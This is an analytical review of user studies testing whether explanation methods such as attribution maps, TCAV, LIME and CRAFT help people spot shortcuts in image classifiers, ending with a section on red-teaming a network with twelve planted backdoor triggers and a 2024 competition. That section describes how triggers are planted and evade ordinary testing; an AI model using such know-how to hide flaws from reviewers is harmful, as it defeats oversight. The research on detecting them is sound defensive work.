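For the network trained on random labels, the medians were 1 for Gradient, 2 for SmoothGrad and 1 for Integrated Gradients. The SmoothGrad median is probably a mistake. A median of 2 means at least half the ratings were 2 or higher, so the mean could not be below 1.5, but the researchers report a mean of 1.31. They may have swapped the SmoothGrad median with the one for Integrated Gradients, whose mean was 1.94.

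Adebayo and colleagues concluded that participants failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the predicted labels. This is convincing for the broken networks, which were right about as often as guessing among ten breeds. The network with random labels had an accuracy of 11.8%, and the one with a reset final layer 9.8%. Most of their labels would have been visibly wrong, so participants could reject these networks without a map.

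The same explanation does not work for the network with planted backgrounds. The researchers tested it on pictures that also had the planted backgrounds, where it was more accurate than the normal network. If the pictures on each screen were a random sample, a participant would have seen four correct labels about 96% of the time for this network and about 69% of the time for the normal one (0.991⁴ and 0.91⁴). People who judged by the labels alone should therefore have rated the network with planted backgrounds at least as highly as the normal one. But participants rated it 1.5 points lower on average with Gradient maps and 1.8 points lower with SmoothGrad.

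With Integrated Gradients, participants rated the network with planted backgrounds about a quarter of a point higher than the normal one. They saw the same kind of picture as with the other maps, so this happened even though odd pictures, such as a dog pasted into a canyon, might have made them suspicious. Ratings of the network with planted backgrounds were significantly higher with Integrated Gradients than with SmoothGrad (p < 0.0001) or Gradient (p = 0.0011), while SmoothGrad and Gradient did not differ significantly (p = 0.137). So the maps influenced people's judgments, and two of the three did so in the right direction.

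The researchers gave more weight to the spread of the ratings. Some participants still recommended the network with planted backgrounds, and as a group they did not reject it as clearly as the broken ones. That matters for a safety check, where one careless approval can be enough to deploy a faulty model. In the thesis, Adebayo finds no clear takeaway for this network because the recommendations vary so widely. Both descriptions are fair, but neither shows that people could not use the maps at all.

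The statistics cannot settle the question, because each test compares the three maps for a single network, and none compares the normal network with the one that had planted backgrounds. The tests also treat the ratings as independent, although every participant apparently rated each network with all three maps. Ignoring this usually makes differences harder to detect, so the significant differences would probably remain significant if the tests accounted for it.

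The design has two larger gaps. First, no group saw the labels without a map, so there is no baseline. Second, the team checked that a network depended on the planted backgrounds by showing it backgrounds without animals, but reports this check only for a separate classifier of birds and dogs, which recognised 97% of the empty backgrounds. For the ten breeds, the evidence is that planted backgrounds raised accuracy from 91.0% to 99.1%, which suggests that the network used them but does not measure how much.

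Adebayo and colleagues caution that most people know what a pug looks like, so they can check the labels themselves. People might depend more on the maps if they had to judge a model for something they knew nothing about.

### Tag, stripe and blur

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues established the correct answers more carefully, planting three cues one at a time. The tag is a small text label with the letters "MGH", like the hospital marks on radiographs. The stripe is a pair of vertical stripes. The blur softens the background and leaves the rest of the image sharp. The researchers call the tag and the stripe visible and the blur non-visible, although someone comparing a blurred image with the original would probably notice the difference.

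They planted the cues in hand radiographs, from which the model estimates a child's age group; knee radiographs, from which it grades arthritis; and photographs of the same ten dog breeds. Each cue marked only one class. In the hand radiographs, for example, the tag appeared on every pre-puberty image and no others. In the 2020 study, by contrast, every breed had its own background.

To find out whether a trained model relied on a cue, the researchers calculated a spurious score. They took images without the cue that the model did not assign to the target class, added the cue, and counted how many the model now assigned to the target class:

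spurious score = images that move into the target class ÷ images that started outside it

Suppose a model assigns 200 hand radiographs to age groups other than pre-puberty. The researchers paste the tag into each one, and the model now assigns 176 of them to pre-puberty, for a score of 176 / 200 = 0.88. The researchers call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85 for any cue, so this one qualifies.

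A normal model has to score below 0.1 for all three cues in every class, which means 15 scores for the five age groups and 30 for the ten dog breeds. If the tag changed the model's prediction for only 14 of the 200 radiographs, the score of 0.07 would pass, but the model could still fail on another cue. A model with a score of 0.5 is neither normal nor spurious, and the researchers left such models out of the comparison.

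Like the measurements in Two4Two, the score doesn't depend on any explanation method. It also measures how strong the shortcuts were. They moved more than 85% of images into one class, almost overriding the rest of the picture. Changing the animal's colour in Two4Two flipped 7% of the labels, though the two figures aren't exactly comparable because Two4Two counts label changes in either direction. If people miss a shortcut as strong as these, the reason can't be that it barely affects the model.

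However, a low score means only that a model relies little on the three cues the researchers tested. A normal model could still rely on something else in the dog photographs, and a participant who noticed this and gave it a low rating would appear to be mistaken.

### The design of the 2022 study

The researchers used only dog-breed models for the user study, presumably because most people can't judge a radiograph. They recruited 200 participants and randomly assigned them to two groups. Only the "forewarned" group was told explicitly about the potential shortcuts. The other group was called "blinded" because it got no warning, but the explanations were not hidden from it.

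Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, again from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and explained their decision. They judged normal and spurious models under four conditions:

- SmoothGrad attribution maps.
- TCAV scores for a set of concepts.
- Training-point ranking based on influence functions.
- Predictions only, with no explanation (the control condition).

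The ranking was the least direct of these. Influence functions take a lot of computation for a large network and can be inaccurate, so the researchers trained a simpler linear model to imitate the network and calculated the influence on that. The ranking therefore describes a close copy of the network, whose outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original's.

The participants' backgrounds were mixed:

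| Experience with machine learning | Participants |
|---|---|
| Researcher | 30 |
| Practitioner | 21 |
| Major familiarity | 50 |
| Limited familiarity | 47 |
| None | 52 |

About half of the 200 participants had trained a model before. The researchers present the results as evidence about how explanations work for practitioners, but only 51 participants described themselves as researchers or practitioners, and slightly more than that were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers do not report the ratings separately by experience, so the study can't show whether experts would have done better.

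### The median ratings

The study has 16 conditions, which combine four kinds of help, two kinds of model and two groups. The table gives the median rating for each. An asterisk marks results the researchers report as statistically significant.

| Help | Blinded, normal model | Blinded, spurious model | Forewarned, normal model | Forewarned, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
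| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Training-point ranking | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues looked at whether participants rejected the spurious model. No blinded group did, since the lowest median rating among them was 3, the middle of the scale. Among the forewarned groups, only the TCAV group had a median below 3. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations work for people who don't know about the shortcut, and that only TCAV works for people who do.

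A useful explanation should lead people to rate a spurious model lower than a normal one. Among blinded participants, who received no warning, those with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal model a 4 and the spurious model a 3. The control group, which saw only predictions, gave both models a 4. Participants who used the training-point ranking gave both a 3.

The gap between the two models' median ratings was the same size after the warning. Forewarned participants with SmoothGrad again gave 4 and 3. Those with TCAV gave 3 and 2, a point lower for each model than the blinded group, and this general drop produced the median of 2 that counts as a rejection. On these medians, the warning made TCAV users stricter, but there is no sign that it made them better at telling the models apart.

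Suppose one reviewer rates a sound model 5 and a spurious model 3, while another rates them 3 and 1. Both have noticed that something is wrong with the spurious model and rate it two points lower, but only the second passes if the test is whether they reject it. A test that looks only at the spurious model ignores how strict each reviewer was to begin with, which the ratings of the sound model show.

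The two studies also differ in what counts as a rejection. In 2020, the network with planted backgrounds had a median rating of 2 with Gradient and SmoothGrad maps, and the researchers concluded that participants did not convincingly reject it. In 2022, they counted a median of 2 with TCAV as a rejection. They may have considered the whole distribution of ratings, since they describe a wide spread in 2020, but neither paper gives a threshold.

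The one-point gaps are also weak evidence, because a median on a five-point scale can change by a whole point when one person changes their rating. If 13 of 25 people choose 4 and 12 choose 3, the median is 4. If one of the 13 had chosen 3, the median would be 3. The researchers do not report how many people rated each combination, or whether the same people rated both the normal and the spurious model.

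The asterisks don't show whether any explanation widened the gap between the normal and the spurious model, because the researchers didn't test that. They compared each explanation with the control condition and with the other explanations, separately for each model. It also isn't clear which comparison each asterisk refers to. If it is the one with the control condition, then blinded participants rated the spurious model significantly lower with any of the three explanations than without one, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the explanations were ineffective. The blinded SmoothGrad group's ratings of the normal model would also differ significantly from the control group's, even though both medians are 4. That is possible because the tests compare means, but the table doesn't show which mean was higher.

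### The forewarned control group

Participants who saw only predictions preferred the model with the shortcut, rating it 4 and the normal model 3, even though they had been warned that models might have one.

This could be chance, for the reasons above, or it could result from the information these participants had. In the 2020 study, the network with planted backgrounds was right more often than the normal one because the test pictures contained the same cue as the training pictures. If the same was true in 2022, the spurious model would have looked more accurate, and participants who worried about defects and checked for wrong labels would have found fewer of them. The researchers do not report the accuracy of the models in the user study, so this is a guess.

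If the guess is right, predictions alone are a worse baseline here than in Two4Two. The sorted grid in that experiment let participants compare the two ends, but a list of correct labels on a few dogs doesn't let people see what the model's correct answers have in common. A grid of dogs sorted by the score for the target breed might have placed all the tagged dogs at one end. The 2022 study did not include a condition like that, so it doesn't show how well people could do with a good display of the model's outputs and no explanation.

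### What the TCAV participants saw

Adebayo and colleagues present TCAV scores as a bar chart with one bar for each concept that someone has supplied. For the dog breeds, the ordinary concepts were floppy ears, erect ears, type of head and colour. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks, looked at one image of each breed and recorded which of these features it had. The researchers do not state whether the chart that blinded participants saw also had a bar for the planted cue, and the TCAV result depends heavily on this.

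If the TCAV chart did include the tag, these participants were not really uninformed. A reader who sees a tall bar labelled "tag" next to "floppy ears" learns both that the cue exists and that the model responds to it. Their median of 3 for the spurious model would then be disappointing for TCAV, because the explanation had practically given them the answer and they still did not reject the model.

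If the chart had no bar for the cue, the median of 3 is hard to explain. The researchers also tested the models without participants and found that the scores for ordinary concepts look much the same whether or not a model relies on a shortcut. From those scores alone, blinded participants would have had little reason to rate the spurious model lower than the normal one, yet they did. The lower rating fits better with a chart that included the cue, but it could also be due to chance or to a difference participants noticed in the scores for the dog concepts.

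A third possibility is that only the forewarned participants saw the extra bar. In that case, the study could not separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the bar.

The researchers also do not state which cue the rated spurious model relied on. They say in their introduction that TCAV was effective for visible shortcuts, which suggests that participants saw a model trained on the tag or the stripe. If some participants judged a model trained on the blur, the poor results would be less surprising, because neither attribution maps nor TCAV reliably detected the blur even when the researchers tested for it directly.

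The same uncertainty affects the attribution maps. A SmoothGrad map can highlight a tag only if the picture has one, and the researchers do not report whether the dog photographs did. If they did, blinded participants could have noticed the tag in both the picture and the map. If they didn't, the maps could reveal the problem only by looking strange in some other way.

The general argument for the warning does not depend on these details, because with all three methods, someone usually has to suspect the cue already to choose the right images or concepts. But in the user study, the experimenters chose the images and concepts. The study tested how people interpret explanations prepared for them, and it can't show how often they would have chosen the right images or concepts themselves.

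### Is a deployment rating a good measure?

To give a spurious model a low rating, a participant has to notice the cue, conclude that the model relies on it, regard that as a defect, and consider the defect serious enough to advise against using the model. An explanation can help with the first two steps, but the other two depend on the participant's standards.

Sixt and colleagues saw this in their pilot studies, where people approved a model they knew was biased. This is one reason they asked about individual properties instead. They do not report how many people did this, so it is hard to say how much it would change the results of the two Adebayo studies, though a few people would be enough to change them.

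For example, suppose that an explanation reveals the shortcut to 80 of 100 participants. Forty of them consider it serious and give the model a 2. The other 40 think that it doesn't matter for a dog classifier and give the model a 4, as do the 20 who noticed nothing. The median rating is then 4, the same as if nobody had seen an explanation. Someone looking only at the median might conclude that the explanation had failed, although most participants had found the shortcut.

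The people who gave a 4 would not necessarily be wrong either. The testers in the 2020 study had to decide whether a model was ready to sell, but as far as the published instructions show, nobody told them what pictures the customers would use. If the customers' beagles also stood in canyons, the model would work well for them. The researchers had decided that a spurious model should not pass, but a participant could understand the model perfectly and disagree. Participants would be less likely to disagree if the stakes were higher, as with a hospital's fracture model, or if the task said that customers would take photographs in all kinds of places.

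Low ratings are also ambiguous. In the 2020 study, participants with Integrated Gradients gave the normal network a mean rating of 2.81, a full point lower than participants with the other maps did. They may simply have disliked maps that were hard to read. The ranking of training images had a similar effect in 2022, when blinded participants with the ranking gave the normal model a 3, while the control group gave it a 4. If a method lowers the ratings of every model, some spurious models will fall below the threshold for rejection, but so will some good ones.

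For judging whether explanations lead to better decisions, the rating is closer to the real outcome than the Two4Two questions about relevant properties. A reviewer who notices that a model relies on a hospital tag but approves it anyway has not prevented any harm, and only a question about the decision would reveal this. However, both studies use the rating to measure whether an explanation has revealed a shortcut, and it is a poor measure of that.

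Asking two questions would separate whether participants noticed the shortcut from how strict they are about deployment. Participants could first name anything the model seems to rely on that it shouldn't, then rate whether they would deploy it. Both Adebayo studies asked people to justify their ratings, which is a partial substitute. Another option is to show participants a normal and a spurious model side by side and ask which one has the problem. Because everyone would have to choose, a strict reviewer and a lenient one who had both noticed the shortcut would give the same answer.

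## Predicting a biased model's answers: captions, snow and grass

People's ratings of whether a model should be deployed depend on how strict they are as well as on what they have noticed about the model. Other experiments instead ask people how a biased model tells its classes apart, or have them predict its answers. In the studies below, the suspected shortcut was a single, easily visible cue, such as snow behind a wolf or a word printed on a picture.

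### Wolves on snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, an explanation method that hides parts of an image, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The viewer sees only the patches that matter most in the linear model.

"Why Should I Trust You?" tests whether LIME exposes a shortcut by deliberately training a bad classifier. The classifier was trained on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It then labelled 60 further photographs "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

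The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels and no explanations. The classifier had labeled eight correctly, but had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

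| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise in the second row is too large to be chance. Even in the least favorable case, 15 students started naming snow and 2 stopped, which gives a p-value of about 0.002 on a sign test. But the experiment can't show how much of the rise LIME caused. Every student saw the plain photographs first and the explained ones second, so they had twice as long to think about the same ten pictures. Being asked the same question again may also have suggested that they had missed something. A second group that saw the plain photographs twice would have shown how much the extra time and the repeated question mattered.

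Whether students noticed the shortcut did not fully determine whether they trusted the classifier. Before the explanations, 17 students did not trust it but only 12 had named snow, so at least 5 distrusted it for some other reason, perhaps because it got two of the ten pictures wrong. Afterwards, 25 of the 27 students named snow and 3 trusted the classifier, so at least one did both.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) objects that the scenario was very simple, with two classes and an obvious bias, and that the result may not carry over to harder ones. Nearly half of the students did find the snow without help. The paper also describes all ten predictions as incorrect. Had they all been incorrect, the shortcut would have been even easier to spot.

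### Captions under cabs and cucumbers

The question in Kim and colleagues' caption experiment was harder, because the networks did not always use the cue. The researchers trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise, on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They used the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions as the answer key. At 0% noise, every cab had the caption "cab". At 30%, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in about three in ten pictures. At 100%, the caption was always a random word, so it was no use to the network.

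The researchers then recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, which combined the three classes with two kinds of attribution map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the model on a ten-point scale. They also rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

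Workers using the maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 300 judgments, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. For cabs, the correct answer was that both networks relied more on the picture. Workers who judged the 0% network thought the caption mattered more, and those who judged the 100% network saw no clear difference, although its captions had been random words. The share of very confident answers was about the same among right and wrong ones, so workers' confidence didn't indicate whether they had read the maps correctly.

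The answer also depended on the kind of map. Whenever one kind led workers to the right conclusion, the other did not, so someone checking a real model would not know which to trust.

Kim and colleagues call their answer key approximate, and it may be wrong at 0% noise. The network's high accuracy without captions shows that it can classify from the picture alone, but it may still use the caption when there is one. Workers who gave the caption a lot of weight may therefore have been more accurate than their scores indicate. Testing the network on contradictory captions, such as "cucumber" under a cab, would have shown which cue it relies on more. At 100% noise, learning the captions would not have helped the network, so a flawed answer key is a less likely explanation for the workers' uncertainty there.

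The paper contrasts these results with TCAV scores, which closely matched the answer key for cabs and cucumbers. For cucumbers, the score for the picture rose with the noise level, as did the accuracy without captions. But the workers made their judgments from maps and never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment can't show what they would have concluded from the scores. The researchers also knew what to test, and gave TCAV one set of images for the picture and another for the caption. When Adebayo and colleagues later gave people TCAV scores, only the forewarned participants rejected the biased model.

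### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, returned to huskies and wolves with a different measure. They reasoned that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its answers on new images. The model's own output is then the correct answer, so the researchers don't need a list of relevant cues to score participants.

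The researchers trained a network on a similar set of photographs so that it classified by the background, snow or grass, instead of the animal. The analysis covers 242 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 30 in each of eight conditions. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the model's label and, in most conditions, an attribution map, then predicted the model's label for seven new photographs without maps. The researchers withheld the maps because a map could give the label away. The five studied examples stayed available so that participants did not need to memorise them.

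The model was wrong about half of the photographs, so a participant who just named the animal would be right about half the time. Any higher score would reflect some knowledge of the model. Participants also had to pass a practice round, a quiz on the instructions and an attention check in every session. The instructions warned that the AI made mistakes but did not mention backgrounds.

Colin and colleagues put each participant in only one condition. They criticise an earlier study, on tabular data, for showing people the same examples first without explanations and then with them, because people learn from the first round. The 2016 husky experiment also used this order.

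They also added a control condition that the 2016 experiment lacked, in which participants saw a map of the visually striking parts of the photograph, computed without the model. If any overlay helps by making people look more carefully, this group should improve too.

The researchers tested six attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, Occlusion and GradCAM. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. GradCAM combines the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, which are much smaller than the image, and stretches the result to the image's size. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, and the averages are simple means of the three sessions.

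| Condition | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 | 61.6 |
| Control map | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 | 58.6 |
| Gradient | 53.9 | 69.6 | 73.3 | 65.6 |
| Gradient × Input | 65.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 65.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4 | 72.8 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 | 74.0 |
| Occlusion | 71.0 | 75.7 | 78.1 | 74.9 |
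| GradCAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 82.5 |

The researchers summarise each method by its utility, the accuracy of people trained with explanations divided by the accuracy of people trained without them. GradCAM's utility is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. Accuracy differed significantly among the eight conditions (p < 0.001). Of the six methods, only GradCAM (p < 0.001), Occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034) were significantly better than no explanation in pairwise comparisons.

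The control group scored only three points lower than people without any map. Two groups of 30 people answering 21 questions each would typically differ by two or three points by chance, so the data don't support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control does show that an overlay by itself doesn't improve predictions. That makes the GradCAM result more convincing than the one Nguyen and colleagues got with ordinary photographs, where maps that ignored the classifier worked about as well.

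### CRAFT on the same photographs

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, ran the same test with discovered concepts. CRAFT works in five steps:

1. It collects the images that the model assigns to a class, whether or not the model is right.
2. It cuts them into crops and records the network's activations for each crop.
3. It factorises the activations into a small number of concepts, allowing only non-negative numbers.
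4. It ranks the concepts by weakening them at random and measuring how much of the variation in the model's output each one accounts for.
5. For any single image, it draws a separate heatmap for each concept.

This procedure suits a background shortcut. The images that a biased model labels "wolf" include huskies on snow, so their common feature is snow. Some of the crops should also contain only snow, which lets a person see the cue without an animal.

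The researchers tested the full method, a version of it that showed only the concepts without heatmaps for individual images, and ACE, an earlier method that cuts images into segments and groups similar ones.

| Condition | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 68.8 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 71.0 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 82.4 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| CRAFT | 90.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 94.5 |

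With the full CRAFT method, people predicted nearly every answer correctly and scored twelve points higher than people using GradCAM. CRAFT's concepts alone did about as well as GradCAM's maps (84.8% against 82.5%), so most of CRAFT's lead came from showing both what the model responds to and where it appears in the picture. ACE's discovered concepts did no better than Integrated Gradients' maps, so discovered concepts don't always help people more than maps do.

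Fel and colleagues recruited new participants only for the three concept conditions, and their figures for the baseline and the attribution maps are identical to those of Colin and colleagues. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned between concepts and maps, and the two sets of workers may have differed, although the later study's entry requirement was, if anything, lower (5,000 completed tasks instead of 10,000 for workers without the platform's top qualification). Fel and colleagues also report 84 participants but list groups of 32, 22 and 22, which add up to 76, so one of the smaller groups may have had 30 people.

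These problems probably don't fully explain a gap of twelve points. But the two papers share several authors, including Thomas Fel, a joint first author of both. *VisionLogic* (2025) later reused the design, again with huskies and wolves, and included ACE and CRAFT as comparisons.

### What a correct prediction shows

Anyone who correctly predicts 95% of the answers of a model that is wrong half the time must be using something that goes along with the background, because going by the animal would give only 50%. The averages allow a rough estimate of how many people found this cue, if we assume that those who found it always predict correctly and everyone else is right half the time. If a group's accuracy is 80%, then 60% of its members found the cue, since 60% + half of the remaining 40% = 80%. On these assumptions, about 26% of people without an explanation had found the cue in the last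 session, against 68% with GradCAM and 91% with CRAFT. The real figures will differ, because people who know the rule still make mistakes and others have theories that are partly right.

Correct predictions don't show that people could say what the cue was. A participant who could see the five latest examples could choose the label of the most similar one without realizing that the model uses snow. If the snowy photographs are also the light ones, the score also can't distinguish participants who think the cue is snow from those who think it is brightness. The 2016 classifier responded to a light area at the bottom of a picture as well as to snow, and someone who thought it was detecting snow would have predicted most of its answers.

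The measure also shows only whether people found the cue that dominates the model's decisions. In Two4Two, the position of the legs decided the great majority of cases, so a participant who noticed only the legs could have predicted most of the network's answers and missed both shortcuts. The husky model had no second cue. A high prediction score is therefore good evidence that someone has found a shortcut if the model relies on nothing else, but poor evidence if the shortcut changes the answer only in close cases.

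Half of the model's answers were wrong, which is useful for scoring but unusual in practice. A reviewer would normally see few of the huskies on snow that reveal the shortcut. Participants in both husky experiments saw only a biased model, so neither experiment could show whether people would wrongly suspect an unbiased one. Someone who suspected the background of every model would have done well. The caption experiment did include models that relied on the legitimate cue, and people often blamed the caption even for these models.

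### Why explanations helped here and not on Two4Two

In the husky photographs, a map only has to show a location. If the background lights up, the viewer can rule out the animal, leaving only snow or grass. On Two4Two's animals, colour and shape share the same pixels, so a highlight can't separate them. Similarly, when Colin and colleagues used photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, which look much alike, no attribution method helped participants do better than the group without explanations. Across their tests, maps helped less when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes. Fel concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), that attribution maps are sufficient for identifying biases in simple contexts but ineffective in complex ones.

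However, a separate location is not enough, because the captions were also clearly apart from the object and workers still did no better than guessing. One difference is that these workers had to weigh the picture against the caption, since both could matter to the network, while people with a map of a husky only had to notice that the animal didn't matter.

The kind of map probably mattered too. Colin and colleagues suggest that a plain gradient map breaks a large important area, such as a snowy background, into scattered specks, which makes it hard to see that the whole area matters. GradCAM and Occlusion mark broad regions, and they did best on huskies and wolves. On photographs of leaves, where the model relied on veins and edges, the plain gradient was among the best methods. For the husky photographs, simpler maps (those that compress to smaller files) also tended to be more useful.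 The caption experiment used only Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both work pixel by pixel. But SmoothGrad helped with the huskies, so the choice of map can't be the whole explanation.

Another difference is that people are familiar with snow and can easily associate it with wolves, but they have no expectations about a Peeky. The students in 2016 had also studied machine learning and knew that classifiers pick up accidental patterns. By the time of the later experiments, the husky and wolf example had become a standard illustration of this, and some workers may have heard of it. That can't explain why explanations helped, because the group without explanations should have included about as many of these workers, and it averaged only 62%. But a familiar cue may make a map easier to use, because one highlighted patch of snow is enough to suggest the answer.

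Finally, the baseline was weaker than the one in Two4Two, which showed 50 images at once, sorted by the network's score. Participants without explanations in the later husky experiment studied five labelled photographs at a time. None of these experiments included a sorted grid of huskies and wolves, which would have put the snowy pictures at one end and the grassy ones at the other. Many people would probably have seen the pattern in such a grid without a map or a concept.

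## Naming a planted trigger

A participant can predict a husky classifier's answers without being able to say that it responds to snow. Other experiments test participants on the cue itself by having them pick it from a list, say whether it affected a prediction, or judge a written description of it.

Casper, Li and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,000 participants, for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 triggers, each tied to one label, in a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Researchers call this kind of flaw a trojan or a backdoor.

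A trigger resembles a shortcut such as a hospital tag, but it causes wrong answers on the few pictures that contain it. A tag usually appears with the correct label. The planted triggers lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would show little sign of them.

### The twelve triggers

| Kind | What sets it off | Triggers | How often it produces the planted label |
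|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture somewhere in the image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style | The whole image takes on the look of another picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | An object that is already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31% to 43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers work on any image, and the others work on only one category. The green star, for example, makes the network label wallets as orangutans but does not have this effect on other pictures. Casper and colleagues consider natural objects the most realistic kind of trigger, since a network can learn an accidental association with an everyday object from any collection of photographs.

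The researchers picked the labels at random. A fork makes the network output "cicada", and an apple makes it output "bucket". Nobody could guess these pairings from general knowledge, unlike the pairing of wolves with snow.

### Attribution maps against an edge detector

Before involving any participants, Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. For each of two networks with the same triggers, they made a map for each of 100 images and calculated its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask showing where the patch was. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network.

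Only Occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods did slightly better than the detector on average. Five of the six methods that alter the image and record how the output changes beat the edge detector on average, but only one of the ten gradient-based methods did. Occlusion's maps were also among the most helpful in the husky experiment by Colin and colleagues.

The test supplied the images a reviewer would most need, and Casper and colleagues regard it as a test under ideal conditions. Someone who already has a picture of a smiley face labelled "bullfrog" may be able to work out what went wrong without a map.

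A map that correlates poorly with the mask could still help a person find the trigger, though. A patch covers about 8% of the image. If a map marks a quarter of the patch and nothing else, its correlation with the mask is only 0.48, but anyone who sees the map would know exactly where to look. The experiment shows that most maps outline the trigger poorly, but it doesn't show that people can't find the trigger with them.

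### Choosing from eight options

The main study used feature synthesis methods, which don't require any images containing the trigger. They create a picture, or choose an existing one, that raises the network's score for a particular class. If a network labels images containing a fork as "cicada", a picture that strongly raises the cicada score may contain something like a fork.

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing versions and two of their own:

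| Method | What participants saw | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Reconstructions from a technique designed to recover triggers | Among the worst |
| Fourier feature visualisation (two versions) | Abstract images that strongly activate the class output, or neurons inside the network | Among the worst |
| CPPN feature visualisation, inner neurons | Abstract images made by a small pattern-drawing network | In between |
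| CPPN feature visualisation, class output | The same kind of image, made for the class itself | Among the best |
| Adversarial patch | Small synthetic pictures that push the network towards the class | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (two versions) | Similar pictures, made with an image generator so that they look more natural | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Small real pictures that have a similar effect | Among the best |

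Casper and colleagues divided the participants into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one method, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For every trigger, a participant looked at ten images and chose which of eight options the images most resembled. The options were pictures for the patches and styles, and words for the natural objects. The researchers chose wrong options with a similar colour or meaning, to make them moderately difficult to rule out. They also discarded the answers of anyone who failed an attention check.

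Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. On average, none of the nine methods led people to the right answer more than half the time. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean that about 43% of people had recognised it, since an eighth of the other 57% would be right by luck. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the best average, but the lead over the best single method was not statistically significant.

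No method succeeded with the style triggers. Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be unable to depict a style, or that crowd workers can't recognise one from such images. Most methods create a separate object or patch, while a style changes the whole picture. Properties with no specific location, such as the animal's colour in Two4Two, have caused trouble in other experiments too.

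A score above chance doesn't always show that people recognised the trigger. With 100 people per question, random guessing would rarely produce more than about 19% correct, but people who see nothing useful don't necessarily guess at random. Casper and colleagues suspect that this happened with some styles and TABOR, whose images were essentially noise. Participants may have chosen the correct option because the noise looked slightly more like it than like the others.

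The study also had no simple baseline, such as a group shown ordinary photographs that the network labelled "cicada". The network gives that label to 31% of pictures with forks, so some of these photographs might have shown forks. This baseline would not have worked for the emoji or the styles, which ordinary photographs don't contain, but it would have shown how much the synthesis added for the natural objects.

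SNAFUE comes closest to this baseline because it shows real pictures. It first makes synthetic patches, then searches a collection of about 265,000 small images for those that produce the most similar activations in the network. It drops candidates that the network treats as similar to the class itself and keeps the ten that raise the class score most. Its success suggests that real examples can help people here too, but the search is far more elaborate than sorting images by score. Even when the researchers added the four patch triggers themselves to the collection, SNAFUE put the right one in its top ten in only two cases.

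Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis achieves more than attribution while needing less, since it works without images containing the trigger. This is plausible, but the two parts of the study measured different things. No participant saw an attribution map, and nobody calculated how well the synthesised images matched a mask. A direct comparison would have required asking people the same eight-option question after showing them attribution maps.

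### The 2024 competition

The benchmark then became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two challenges. In one, entrants had to produce images or captions that helped people identify the 12 known triggers more often than the previous best of 49%. The organisers evaluated the four featured entries with the same eight-option question, again using 100 people.

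An entry by Yun and co-authors set a new record. It trained an image generator to produce patches that push the network towards the planted label, and penalised patches that look like the label's own category, because a picture that raises the score for "bullfrog" could simply show a bullfrog. Even with the new entries, the style triggers remained hard to identify. But across the 2023 study and the competition, people had identified every patch and natural-object trigger with the help of more than one method.

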